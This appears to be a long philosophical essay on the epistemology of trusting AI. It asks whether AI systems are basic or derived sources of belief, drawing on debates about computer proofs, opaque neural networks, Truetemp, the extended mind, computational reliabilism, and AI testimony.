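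Thomas Tymoczko, writing in 1979, thought that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed mathematics. On his account the computer is a derived source of belief, because anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably give true results. Nobody can establish that premise about equipment by pure thought, so he concluded that knowledge of the theorem is empirical, like knowledge that a chemist gets from an instrument. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that anyone who accepts the theorem must change the concept of proof.

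Burge (1998) replied that the computer is more like the mathematician's memory than like the chemist's instrument. He calls memory a rational resource, meaning something a person draws on to reason. Eyesight is another when someone uses it to read a diagram in a proof. A thermometer isn't one, because someone who trusts it is doing more than reasoning. Burge's principle is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed."

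Duede and Davey explain why Appel and Haken's program qualifies. The program went through the maps in order and checked each one exactly as its authors would have done, only faster and without getting tired. At any moment they could in principle have said that it was now on map 734 and had reached a certain stage in looking for a colouring. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent to the people who use it. Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from reasoning that the computer had done for them, and a premise about the reliability of computers was no more part of that reasoning than a premise about memory is part of an ordinary proof. (Strictly, as Duede and Davey note, the program settled only the 1,834 maps. Human mathematics showed that the theorem follows from them.)

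The parallel with memory is imperfect because Appel and Haken had to test their program before relying on it, whereas nobody has to establish that memory works before using it. Duede and Davey agree that such tests are necessary to establish that a machine can carry out people's reasoning, but argue that the tests only show what kind of device it is. Once mathematicians are confident about that, the reason to believe the theorem is the reasoning itself. Even so, people seem to acquire the right to rely on a program in a different way than they acquire the right to rely on memory. Tymoczko could say that the evidence he had in mind is needed when the program is tested.

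Burge later gave up a closely related claim. In 1993 he argued that people can know a theorem a priori (without support from experience) because someone told them, which is how most people first learn Pythagoras' theorem. He thought that hearing the words only triggers their understanding. By 2011, as Graham explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, he had decided that support for whatever people learn from others comes partly from perception. A mathematician also has to read the computer's printout, so the same reasoning seems to make knowledge of the four-colour theorem at least slightly empirical. For trust in AI, however, whether people need evidence of reliability first matters more. Burge still held that people are entitled to accept what others tell them and do not have to infer that it is true.

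If Burge is right about the program, he has shown that a program can belong to an existing basic source, not that there is a new one. On his view, someone who checks a few of the maps by hand against the computer's results is using one part of her reasoning to check another, much as she might add up a column of figures twice. This can reveal mistakes, but it can't show that reasoning as a whole is reliable.

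### Simulations and cash tills

Some philosophers of science have extended Burge's account to computer simulations of the physical world. Suppose a program uses equations for how water flows and measurements of a riverbed to forecast next week's flood. The support for the forecast comes from the evidence for the equations and measurements, and the computer passes it on, roughly as memory passes on the support for a lemma. The scientists' knowledge is empirical only because what they put into the program was empirical. An error in the equations would also pass into the forecast, even if the scientists had a right to rely on the calculation.

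How much checking a person has to do may depend on her purpose. A shop assistant collecting the sum shown on the till can accept it without knowing how the till adds. The manager, who has to make sure the till works, may need to do more, though she in turn may have a right to rely on the company that supplied it. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object to extending entitlement to simulations in this way, because they think scientists must earn their trust in software. The till is also an easy case, since anyone can add up the prices again on paper.

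### Programs that people understand and networks that they don't

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument about Appel and Haken but think it does not cover modern AI. They use Kathleen Creel's distinction between two kinds of transparency. A program is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the procedure it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out that procedure. Appel and Haken's program was transparent in both ways, even though nobody could follow the whole run.

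Neural networks are different. People understand how to train one, and students often write training algorithms in their first course. But training adjusts a vast number of numerical weights, and people generally can't work out from the finished weights what procedure the network follows, even though anyone can print them out.

Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognise which maps need no more than four colours. She tests it on maps that were not in its training data, and it never makes a mistake. Then she runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 maps, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable. She now has strong inductive evidence for the four-colour theorem, because the network has always been right before. But unlike Appel and Haken, she cannot regard the machine as having done her reasoning for her, because she might be able to tell which map it is working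 on, but not how it is evaluating the map.

People can still gain mathematical knowledge with the help of an opaque system if they can check what it produces. Duede and Davey's example is the cap set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid if no three may lie on a line. Researchers had a large language model write short programs for generating such sets, scored the results automatically, and gave the better programs back to the model to improve. In eight dimensions this process found a set of 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496. Nobody understood how the model arrived at its programs, but mathematicians gained their knowledge by checking the set.

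Duede and Davey also describe how people could check output that is too long to read. Suppose a language model produces a purported proof that is far too long for a person to read, but is written in a formal language as a series of small steps. People can then write a second program, a proof checker, which confirms that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step follows from earlier ones by a standard rule. The checker is transparent, in that its programmers could in principle say at any moment which step it is on and which rule it is checking. If it finds no errors, they know that the proof is correct and its conclusion is true, even though nobody could read the proof or understands how the model found it.

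They believe the claim because of the checker's result, not because the model claimed to have proved it. This method is already in use. A mechanical proof system checked the whole of a new proof of the four-colour theorem that appeared in 2005.

The proof checker gives weaker support to the idea that AI could be a basic source of belief than it may seem to. A transparent proof checker is a tool that people understand, so they can use it to check a proof too long for anyone to read, if the model has written the proof formally. Duede and Davey's method makes an opaque system safe to use by removing the need to trust it.

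The method also does not work everywhere. If a model claims to have a proof but cannot produce it, Duede and Davey think that people have only inductive grounds for believing the claim. They leave it open whether scientists could build similar checkers outside mathematics. That looks difficult because, for example, a forecast of a new drug's effects over forty years does not consist of steps that each follow from axioms.

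### Whether people need to understand the system

Memory and eyesight are opaque to their owners too. A mathematician who remembers a lemma can't describe the steps by which her brain retrieved it, and nobody fully understands the processing by which she recognises symbols on a blackboard. Yet Duede and Davey count memory, and eyesight when she reads a proof, among the resources she may rely on without testing them. If opacity alone removed the right to rely on something, she would have no right to rely on these either.

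Duede and Davey could reply that understanding is what makes an outside device count as someone's own reasoning. A person's memory is already her own, but a program is not, and it is hard to see how she could have delegated a piece of reasoning to it without knowing which piece. Preservative memory also gives back only what she put into it, so the support she already had for a lemma still counts, whereas a neural network gives her answers for which she never had any support. Eyesight gives people new beliefs too, but it is a natural ability, and Burge explains the right to rely on it partly by the history of interaction between perceivers and the things they perceive.

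This is a good reply about reasoning, but Burge's account of learning from other people complicates it. He imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations are so obscure that nobody understands her reasoning. In his view, her listeners lack the kind of support for her results that Appel and Haken had for theirs, although a good enough track record would give them inductive support. Duede and Davey add that inductive support would not amount to mathematical knowledge. But in 1993 Burge thought that a pupil could know Pythagoras' theorem by hearing it from a teacher, even though the pupil understands the proof no better than the genius's listeners understand hers. The relevant difference may be that other people can follow the teacher's proof, but then the believer herself does not need to understand the reasoning.

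Duede and Davey's condition seems about right as a test of whether a machine is doing a particular person's reasoning. It is too strict as a test of whether she may rely on the machine without evidence, since she relies on her own eyes and other people's words without meeting that condition. She might still be entitled to rely on an opaque system this way if it became one of her own faculties, as eyesight is.

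### A thermometer in the head

Keith Lehrer described a person with an opaque faculty of this kind in his 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, and it makes him think of the correct temperature. Truetemp does not know he has the device. He is only slightly puzzled by his obsessive thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without checking a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether these thoughts are reliable.

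Like Vogel's fuel gauge, Lehrer's story was meant as an objection to reliabilism. It is also a problem for the view that an AI system could become a faculty simply by being connected closely enough to its user. Truetemp's device is inside his head, it is very accurate, and he believes what it makes him think.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* offers one explanation of what he lacks, based on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the knower's good qualities. An archer becomes skilled by practising and following instructions, but Truetemp never did anything to learn to detect temperatures. He also lacks curiosity and conscientiousness, since he doesn't ask where the thoughts come from or whether they are true. He isn't to blame for this, because the surgery made him so incurious, but it is still a defect. However, this explanation would also count against ordinary eyesight. Hardly anyone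 takes lessons in seeing or investigates whether her eyes are accurate, and people still know what is in front of them.

Lehrer's own explanation has the same problem. If Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no idea whether his thoughts are reliable, the child who sees the apple may lack it for the same reason.

A better explanation is that Truetemp has a reason for doubt. He suddenly began having precise thoughts about the temperature, and as far as he knows, people have no sense that could produce them. Contrary evidence can remove an entitlement, and this evidence seems strong enough that he should at least check a thermometer. Suppose instead that everyone in Truetemp's community had grown up with such a device. None of them would find the thoughts strange, and they would talk about the temperature as casually as other people talk about colours. It is much harder to deny that they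 would know how hot it was, even if none of them could explain how they knew.

Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, argues that Lehrer left too much out of the story. He examined studies of real people who had received new perceptual faculties, and found that they adapt through a long and difficult process in which they acquire new cognitive skills and their neural circuits reorganise. If Truetemp forms accurate beliefs about the temperature as easily as Lehrer describes, then the designers of his faculty must have given him these skills and neural changes as well as the device under his scalp. Beebe finds that once readers understand this, they no longer think that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified. He concludes that the case is not a clear counterexample to reliabilism.

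If Beebe is right about his readers, a device counts as a faculty because of how it works with the rest of the person's mind, and it matters little that the device is artificial or that the person doesn't understand it. But Beebe's Truetemp gets his skills ready-made, whereas the people in the studies worked for theirs and could learn along the way which of their new impressions to trust. A reader might feel better about Truetemp's beliefs because she imagines that he went through the same process.

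Burge's view of a similar case supports the idea that people can gain knowledge from thoughts that bypass their ordinary senses. Graham reports a thought experiment in which creatures communicate without seeing or hearing one another. When one intends to assert something, a physical process carries the assertion straight to the other's brain and causes understanding there. Burge thinks the second creature could gain knowledge this way if the process were part of a natural and reliable ability to understand others. Truetemp's thoughts also bypass his ordinary senses, but they come from a device that someone secretly put there.

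Even if Truetemp's device becomes one of his faculties, anyone can still test its reliability by comparing his temperature beliefs with a thermometer. So integration could entitle a user to trust an AI system without making the system basic in Alston's sense.

### Minds that extend into devices

In their 1998 article *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a device might become part of a person's mind without being inside her head. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They mention four features that make this plausible. Otto uses the notebook constantly, he can consult it easily,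 he automatically accepts what he finds in it, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were unsure whether the last feature is essential.

Rufener (2011), in *The Four-Color Theorem Solved, Again*, applied the extended mind to computer proofs and rejected Tymoczko's view that they give mathematicians a new, empirical kind of justification. Rufener therefore agrees with Burge about the theorem, but their approaches could easily lead to different conclusions about neural networks. Burge's argument depends on the computer reasoning as Appel and Haken would have. Clark and Chalmers care about the role that something plays in a person's life, so Otto does not need to know how his notebook works. If playing the right role were enough, an opaque AI system could become part of its user's mind as easily as a transparent one.

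Even if an AI counted as part of the user's mind, the user would not necessarily know more. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind and someone has altered the address in it, he has a false belief, just as he would if his memory had failed. Showing that AI extends the mind is therefore not enough to show that it extends human knowledge. That also requires a reason to think the AI is reliable, or an entitlement like Burge's that depends on its reliability.

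### What a chatbot lacks

A present-day chatbot is like Otto's notebook in some ways. Many people carry one everywhere on their phones, consult it many times a day and accept most of its answers. But they did not put the answers there. When Otto looks up the museum, he gets back something he once had his own reasons to believe. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rare disease gets a statement she has never considered, so she has no earlier support for it of the kind that preservative memory would have kept.

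She also has to read the answer and decide whether to believe it, whereas beliefs from eyesight rarely involve such a decision. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who developed his own theory of entitlement, thought that people have a right to these beliefs because they can't avoid them: "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." A person looking at a bright screen can't help believing that it is bright, so it makes no sense to tell her that she ought not to. Dretske added that she loses this right if a responsible person in her position would not have formed the belief, as when she has good evidence that the screen is a poster. A chatbot's user can ignore the answer or look for a second opinion, so she does not have this kind of entitlement.

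Dretske's theory also seems to make it too easy for a device to earn trust. If people had a right to whatever beliefs they couldn't resist, an AI system could give them that right by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Dretske's appeal to a responsible person would prevent this only if there were evidence she could respond to. Burge's theory avoids this result because it requires the source of an entitlement to be reliable.

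Perhaps people have a right to believe a chatbot, as they have a right to believe one another. Burge holds that a person may accept something intelligible that someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He argues that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is a sign of truth. In 1998 he treated the computer's printouts as intelligible presentations, and a chatbot's answers are at least as intelligible. But on his account a person who learns something from another also depends on the support that the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, had for it. Appel and Haken understood the reasoning behind the printouts. A chatbot's answer may rest on good evidence that reached the system through its training, or it may be only a plausible arrangement of words, and the user can't tell which by how well she understands it. Even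 if people have this right, it would make the chatbot more like another speaker than like one of their own faculties.

The most important difference may be how a user learns from mistakes. People's other senses constantly correct their eyesight without deliberate testing, and someone with a new perceptual faculty presumably learns to use it in much the same way. But a user may never find out that a chatbot's statement about a rare disease is false. Regular users do learn something, such as that a system is better at drafting letters than at remembering page numbers. Programmers probably learn more than most, because they can see whether their code runs. In such narrow areas, some people may already be fairly close to having a new skill.

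Suppose a woman has had an implant since childhood that answers questions as they occur to her, and she experiences the answers as her own thoughts. She has had thousands of small corrections over the years, and she hesitates when the implant is likely to be wrong. She has what Truetemp lacked and Beebe's subjects worked to acquire. It is a further question whether it matters that a company designed the implant for its own purposes. But if the implant is reliable, it is hard to find a reason to deny her a right to rely on it that would not also count against relying on memory or eyesight.

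However, she acquired her skill on questions where she could find out that the implant was wrong. If she asks it about something humans cannot check, the answer will come just as smoothly, and she will hesitate no more than usual, because no correction has taught her to. Michael Williams has objected to Dretske that a person can keep an entitlement after an appropriate challenge only if she can defend her belief. If someone asked why she trusted the implant on such a question, she could point out that it had been right about the others, but she would then be relying on its track record after all.

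## The view that trust in AI is always earned through other sources

On the third main view, people can defend their trust in any AI system only by pointing to evidence that it works, as the woman with the implant did. They may rely on a system when their own observation, memory and reasoning, or the word of people they have reason to believe, support doing so. This makes AI a derived source of belief, however capable it becomes.

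Some philosophers who take this approach treat an AI system as an instrument, like a thermometer. Others think that believing it is more like believing a speaker, or like believing the people who built it. The difference matters because people ordinarily expect evidence that an instrument works, but many philosophers think that people may believe one another without evidence that the speaker is reliable.

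### Why instruments need evidence

Much of this debate began with computer simulations, programs that imitate processes such as floods or epidemics. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theoretical principles. Without these, they think, simulation risks becoming little more than speculation. One of the three is not enough on its own. For example, a flood forecast can be wrong because a programmer coded a sound theory badly, or because faultless code uses a theory that is wrong for that kind of river. Measurements of earlier floods can reveal either mistake, but mainly for conditions like those already measured.

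Their opponents hold that scientists are entitled to trust simulations, in the sense Burge described. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, illustrates this kind of entitlement with a driver at a green light. She is entitled to expect the cars facing a red light to stop, though she knows nothing about their drivers or that particular signal. She would lose this entitlement if she saw a car swerving towards the junction, or knew that its driver had just left a bar. Alvarado accepts that people get through ordinary life this way, but argues that such entitlement has never been enough to make a device a scientific instrument.

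Alvarado argues that science has higher standards for belief than everyday life. People who worship an oracle, like scientists who trust an opaque simulation, could say that they have a right to believe it because they have no reason to doubt it, and they understand its workings no better than the scientists understand the simulation's. Scientists should be able to give reasons that the worshippers could not. Alvarado also points out that programmers have to change equations considerably to make a simulation that can run in practice. Evidence for the equations is therefore not enough to support the program, just as someone can accept the laws of optics without having reason to trust a particular telescope. This is a good objection to the idea that a simulation passes on the support for its equations as memory passes on the support for a lemma.

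The argument from scientific standards is weaker when applied to ordinary users. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is not doing science, and may be more like the driver than a physicist. But it seems reasonable for the driver to trust traffic lights without having evidence herself partly because other people have tested the lights and taught drivers to obey them. If nobody had any evidence about an AI system, it would be harder to argue that its users didn't need any.

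Reid would ask why people should demand evidence for a simulation and not for their eyes. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Freiman discusses, answers that people do not need, or cannot have, a rational basis for trusting the senses evolution gave them. Trusting an instrument does require such a basis, which people usually get by using the instrument repeatedly and finding that it works. Lehrer similarly distinguishes reading glasses, which help someone use senses she already trusts, from a microscope, which gives her information she could not otherwise have. To learn from the microscope, she must accept that the device and the theory behind it are trustworthy.

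The appeal to evolution cannot justify trusting the senses, because biologists learned about evolution by using them. A simpler reason to treat instruments differently is that people can usually test an instrument without relying on it, and it isn't arbitrary to ask for evidence they can get. This reason would not apply to an AI system whose outputs nobody could test. Symons and Alvarado's position would then imply that scientists should not trust the system.

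### Grounds for trusting an opaque process

People can have evidence that a process is reliable without being able to follow it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, use this fact to answer a sceptical argument about computers. To follow a computation, a person needs access to every relevant step and enough time to check each one. A programmer who understands her machine's circuits can do this for a program that only prints "hello world", but nobody can do it for a large simulation. If justification required following the computation, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most computational science.

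Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the reliabilist theory that Vogel attacked with the story of Roxanne's gauge. Goldman, who developed that theory, compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck. Similarly, they hold that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if she cannot follow its steps.

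Ordinary reliabilism does not require someone who relies on a simulation to know that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that if she claims that a method for checking the simulation is reliable, she must give reasons for that claim. This requirement partly answers the problem of Roxanne, who could give no reason for trusting her method of checking the gauge. Durán and Formanek also describe four grounds for thinking a simulation is reliable, and warn that some are weaker than others.

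They regard verification and validation as the strongest. Verification means checking whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model that scientists gave it. This includes testing the algorithms, the input data and the size of the errors that arise when a computer replaces a continuous quantity with small steps. Validation means checking whether the model matches the world well enough for its intended use, usually by comparing its results with measurements. People can do something similar with a large language model by comparing its answers with what they know. Verification is harder to apply because nobody wrote down a theory of medicine, for example, for the model to calculate from.

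Another ground for trust is robustness, which means that models with different structures give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts and the other of regions linked by travel. The predicted peak times were close. The share of people infected was 5 to 10% higher in the regional model, which the researchers attributed to its less detailed representation of who meets whom. Agreement between such different models suggests that a result doesn't come from a simplification found in only one of them. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

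Durán and Formanek also count earlier successes and failures as evidence of whether a model is reliable. Engineers choosing a design can draw on what happened when others built something similar, and techniques that have worked repeatedly give some support to new models that use them. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in a completely different field.

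On its own, expert judgement is usually the weakest ground for trusting a simulation. Experts choose the simulation's assumptions and decide what range of results to accept, and they can be idiosyncratic. Their judgement carries more weight in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. With AI, it has another limitation, because if a system surpassed every expert, some of its true answers would fall outside the range experts expect, and they would have trouble telling these from its mistakes.

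All of these grounds can come from mathematics, observation and human judgement. When they do, an opaque system is a derived source under computational reliabilism, and no one has to understand how it works. *Beyond transparency* (2025) takes the same approach to algorithms in general, arguing that people can justify trust in an algorithm by "reliability indicators" outside it, such as formal methods, performance measurements and the skills of the people who build it.

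*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists three groups of these indicators for machine learning, covering a system's technical quality, its use of established scientific knowledge, and its fit with the broader aims for which scientific, academic and public communities accept AI. The last is not obviously evidence that a system's outputs are true. A community of oracle worshippers also accepts its oracle, so acceptance should count only if it is based on good evidence.

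Computational reliabilism also does not yet settle whom to believe when a doctor and an AI system disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* objects to the natural advice of believing whichever is more reliable, because comparisons at different levels of generality can give different answers. For example, a system might beat the average doctor over all patients but do worse than a particular doctor with patients over eighty. Which of them counts as more reliable therefore depends on how one describes the case.

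A more modest claim is that an AI's reliability gives people a reason to use its output in their deliberations, though contrary evidence can defeat that reason. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defends a version of computational reliabilism that makes this claim. It also proposes complementarity as a further indicator of reliability. A team of people and AI has complementarity when it does better than either would alone, so this indicator is available only where someone can score the team's answers.

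### Deferring to a system with a proven record

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the proposal that when an AI system outperforms doctors or other professionals, its output should replace their own reasons altogether. He calls this AI preemptionism. The argument for it is based on accuracy. Suppose a system reads scans correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she always ends up with her own answer, so she is right only 85% of the time. To do better than the system, she must identify cases where she is more likely to be right than it is.

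Lange thinks preemptionism is too risky. The doctor may know something about the patient that the system did not take into account, and the system's good record may lead her to assume that it did. Systems also tend not to hesitate or express doubt as a human expert might, which makes their errors harder to notice. If the doctor replaces her own reasoning with a verdict that comes without reasons, she will not understand the case.

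He proposes that the output should be a weighty reason to combine with the user's other reasons. By default, she should defer to a system that has demonstrated its superior reliability, but she should withhold deference or reconsider it in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
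- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside these situations she defers, so in practice Lange's account may differ from preemptionism mainly in requiring her to stay alert. The account also helps only if she can recognise the situations. Still, it makes authority depend entirely on demonstrated reliability, and Lange concludes that few current systems have earned that authority. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, when they have been through rigorous clinical tests and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

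On this view, a system could not earn authority on questions where nobody could show that it was reliable, unless its success on other questions counted as validation for these. Without that validation, a user would have no grounds for deferring to it, even if it had always been right about those questions.

### Whether an AI system is a speaker

People rarely want formal evidence that a friend is reliable before believing them. If a chatbot's answers were testimony, perhaps its users could believe it in a similar way. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead most philosophers to reject the idea that chatbots can give testimony. They assume that someone who gives testimony must intend to do so, be responsible for the truth of what she says, and be a possible object of trust.

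Conversational systems seem to fail all three. Elizabeth Fricker describes the automatic announcements at railway stations as "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making statements although no person is speaking. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program. Annette Baier thought that people we trust can betray us, not merely disappoint us, and on her view a machine cannot betray us. Philosophers who accept this usually say that people rely on machines but do not trust them, or that trust in a machine is really trust in the people responsible for it, as when someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse trusts the people who built and maintain it.

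The comparison with the bridge suggests a way to treat AI as a derived source without calling it an instrument. Users would believe a system because they believe its developers. But a chatbot's developers never thought of most of its answers, and may know nothing about the subject of a particular one. At most, they can vouch for the system in general, and users who rely on them need them to have good evidence that it is reliable. If the developers got that evidence by testing the system, then the users' trust rests on human testimony, and the developers' trust rests on the kinds of grounds that Durán and Formanek describe. Freiman also notes that many people work on a system, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for a false answer.

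Freiman rejects the idea that a chatbot's answers are the testimony of the many people who wrote its training data, because those people did not intend to give that testimony. He also considers Symons and Alvarado's suggestion that laypeople who act on a hurricane simulation trust the meteorologists who interpret it. That may be right about hurricane simulations, but chatbot users read the output without an expert to interpret it.

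Freiman doesn't think the concept of an instrument fits either. A philosopher explaining how someone learns from the green light on a phone charger would discuss whether the person's eyes work and what caused the light to come on. On Freiman's view, such an explanation leaves out the content of statements in ordinary language and how people depend on one another. He therefore proposed a separate category of technology-based beliefs in 2023, and in 2024 he introduced the term "AI-testimony" for statements that an AI system generates without direct human involvement and that people receive much as they would human testimony.

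The objection to instruments seems weaker than the objection to testimony. People would need the same evidence to trust a fuel gauge that displayed the sentence "the tank is full" as they would to trust one with a needle. A chatbot can state far more things than a gauge can, so people need evidence about more kinds of statement.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a new category does little to answer the questions people have about AI, such as when they may rely on it. Bell proposes that philosophers should reason about an AI system as if it were a human speaker, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. For example, someone choosing between two systems in a field she doesn't know could look for a consensus, a good track record and signs of bias, as she would with two human experts. The method gives less guidance about whether she needs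 such evidence at all. Human speakers usually believe what they say and can suffer for being wrong, and these differences from AI might explain why people may believe one another, but not a machine, without evidence.

### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, treats the two comparisons as complementary, because which one applies depends on how the user treats the output. A user regards a system as a speaker when she believes what it states because it states it, and as an instrument when she uses its output as a sign from which to infer something else. People treat one another in both ways too. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares, took this as a sign that prices would soon fall, and sold his own.

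Iizuka uses a simple model to show how someone who takes output at face value could do well with a mediocre source. In the model, a system's statements are true with probability *a*. The user correctly judges whether a statement is true with probability *b*, and believes only those that seem true to her. A statement is both true and believed with probability *ab*, and both false and believed with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The proportion of the beliefs she forms this way that are true is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the system is right 60% of the time and she judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of them will be true.

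If she cannot check the answers and can only guess, *b* is 50%, the same formula reduces to *a*, and 60% of her beliefs will be true. Filtering then adds nothing to the system's own reliability. If false answers seemed more convincing to her than true ones, filtering would make her beliefs less reliable than the system's answers. Iizuka leaves open how well people can filter AI output, partly because they may unconsciously treat a program as a person and look for the wrong signs of error.

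Using a system as an instrument also requires outside knowledge. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to someone who knows it is fast, which she can learn by comparing it with another clock. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism", but a user who knows the standard word can correct it. Users can learn a system's quirks faster than a person's, because they can repeat a question with small changes and share what they find. But they still need another source to know how to correct its errors.

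Both ways of using AI therefore fit the view that trust in AI is earned through other sources. They also show that this view depends on people having another source.

### Reid's list and Alston's examples

Reid lists testimony as a basic source. Alston does not include it among his examples, but since they are only examples, the omission does not show that he thought testimony was derived. Whether testimony is a basic source matters for AI.

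If Reid was right and chatbots give testimony, people might be unable to vindicate the whole practice of believing what they are told, whether by chatbots or by one another. But AI would then be part of an old basic source and not a new one, just as Burge thought the program used to prove the four-colour theorem was part of human reasoning. Testimony as a whole could be basic even though people can test individual speakers, as a jury may do when it concludes that one witness is lying because three others contradict her. Human testimony could likewise give people reasons to trust or distrust AI systems, so AI systems on their own could still be a derived source. Someone who accepts Freiman's three assumptions can also keep Reid's list of basic sources and deny that AI is on it.

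If testimony is instead a derived source of belief because people can check what others tell them, then AI is also derived wherever people can check its answers. Where they can't, the view needs another reason to call AI derived.

Reductionists think that support for testimony must come from other sources. They face a difficulty even with human speakers, since people often check testimony against more testimony. Someone who doubts the date a friend gives for a battle, for example, might look it up in a book. A reductionist can reply that people have a lifetime's experience of finding out whether speakers were right. Nobody has comparable experience of AI answers that people cannot check. Bell asks whether a version of reductionism is true of AI, but leaves the question open. If one is true, and no other evidence bears on the answers people cannot check, they have no good reason to believe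 them.

### Reading an answer and checking it

There seems to be a quicker argument that AI is always a derived source. AI output reaches people as text on a screen or as speech, so they must see or hear it to learn from it. Sosa's account encourages this argument, because he holds that a justified belief in an instrument's reliability ultimately derives from perception. He extends the point to other people, whose minds we know about only through instruments such as language.

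The argument is mistaken because receiving an answer is different from having a reason to think it is true. Suppose that two AI systems disagree about whether a new drug will still be safe after forty years of use, and that nobody can check either answer. A person with perfect eyesight can read both answers, but her eyesight gives her no reason to believe one over the other. To believe that the drug is safe, she needs a reason to think that the system that gave that answer tends to be right.

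If a source were derived just because people have to perceive its answers, Reid could not have counted testimony as basic, since people have to hear or read what others tell them. Burge later held that perception supplies part of the support for what people learn from others, but this does not help the argument either. Reading an answer correctly is necessary for learning from it but provides only part of the support.

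Perception can justify trust in an AI system when people see that its answers were right, as when doctors see patients recover. The view that AI is a derived source of belief has to rely on observations like these or on the other grounds that Durán and Formanek describe.

### When AI supplies the grounds

The grounds for trusting a system can themselves be unreliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which simulates how people of different groups come to live apart. If researchers place the people at the start using a random number generator whose numbers are not really random, they cannot trust the results. They need reasons to trust the generator, and then reasons to trust whatever test they used on it. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and say they cannot answer the question of where it ends.

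For early simulations, the chain of justification could end with mathematics, observation and human judgement. Durán and Formanek saw that this was becoming less clear. Established science now includes results from simulations, so the two depend on each other. Ajelli and colleagues also used two simulations to support each other.

AI could add many more links to the chain of evidence for trusting it. It could write the verification tests, choose the cases for validation, build the rival models for a robustness analysis and replace the experts. Companies already use AI to produce some of their evidence about AI. The view that trust in AI is earned through other sources holds as long as people can trace the chain back to a source other than AI, for instance by having specialists rate a random sample of the tests that an AI system wrote. AI is then still a derived source, though a long chain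 may give weaker support. If each of five links independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is about 77%.

Suppose instead that in some field every test, rival model and expert opinion comes from AI, and nobody can check any of them independently. Symons and Alvarado would have to say that scientists should not trust AI there, because the evidence they require is missing. Lange's account implies the same, unless validation by other AI systems counts. He does count disagreement between AI systems as a reason to withhold deference. This is not circular, because a person who reads two contradictory answers knows that at least one is wrong, though she would need more evidence to conclude that either system is right.

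Under computational reliabilism, a researcher's belief in an output could still be justified if the system that produced it was in fact reliable. But if someone asked her why she trusted the methods of checking it, she could give only reasons that came from AI. Her argument would be circular in the same way as the track-record argument for perception. If Durán and Formanek accepted her reasons as good, they would concede that AI had become a basic source in that field. If they rejected them, they would have to explain why similar reasons are good enough for perception.

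Anyone who holds that all trust in AI must be earned through other sources has to reject her reasons. One explanation is that people cannot do without their senses but can decline to rely on AI. Even if that is right, the view has a drawback, because people would have to disregard the systems' answers in that field however reliable the systems were.

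## Whether success on checkable questions supports trust in uncheckable ones

The woman with the implant could defend her trust in it only by saying that it had been right about other questions. The three views first disagree about whether this is a good defence. If a system's success on questions that people can check is good evidence that it is right about the ones they can't, then people have an argument for trusting it on both that does not rely on AI, and the system is a derived source of belief. If it is not good evidence, people may have no independent argument for trusting the system on the questions they can't check, and a defender of AI as a basic source could claim that it is one for those questions.

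### A record that fits two hypotheses

Suppose people ask a system 1,000 questions that they can check, and it answers 990 correctly. That result is consistent with the system getting 99% of all questions right, including those no one can check. It is also consistent with the system getting 99% of checkable questions right but only 50% of the others.

By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable it is on each. A score of exactly 990 has a probability of about 13% whether the system is reliable everywhere or only where checked, because the two hypotheses differ only about questions that were not in the test. The score therefore doesn't change the odds between them. A test of a million questions would give a more precise estimate of the system's accuracy on checkable questions, but it would not change these odds either.

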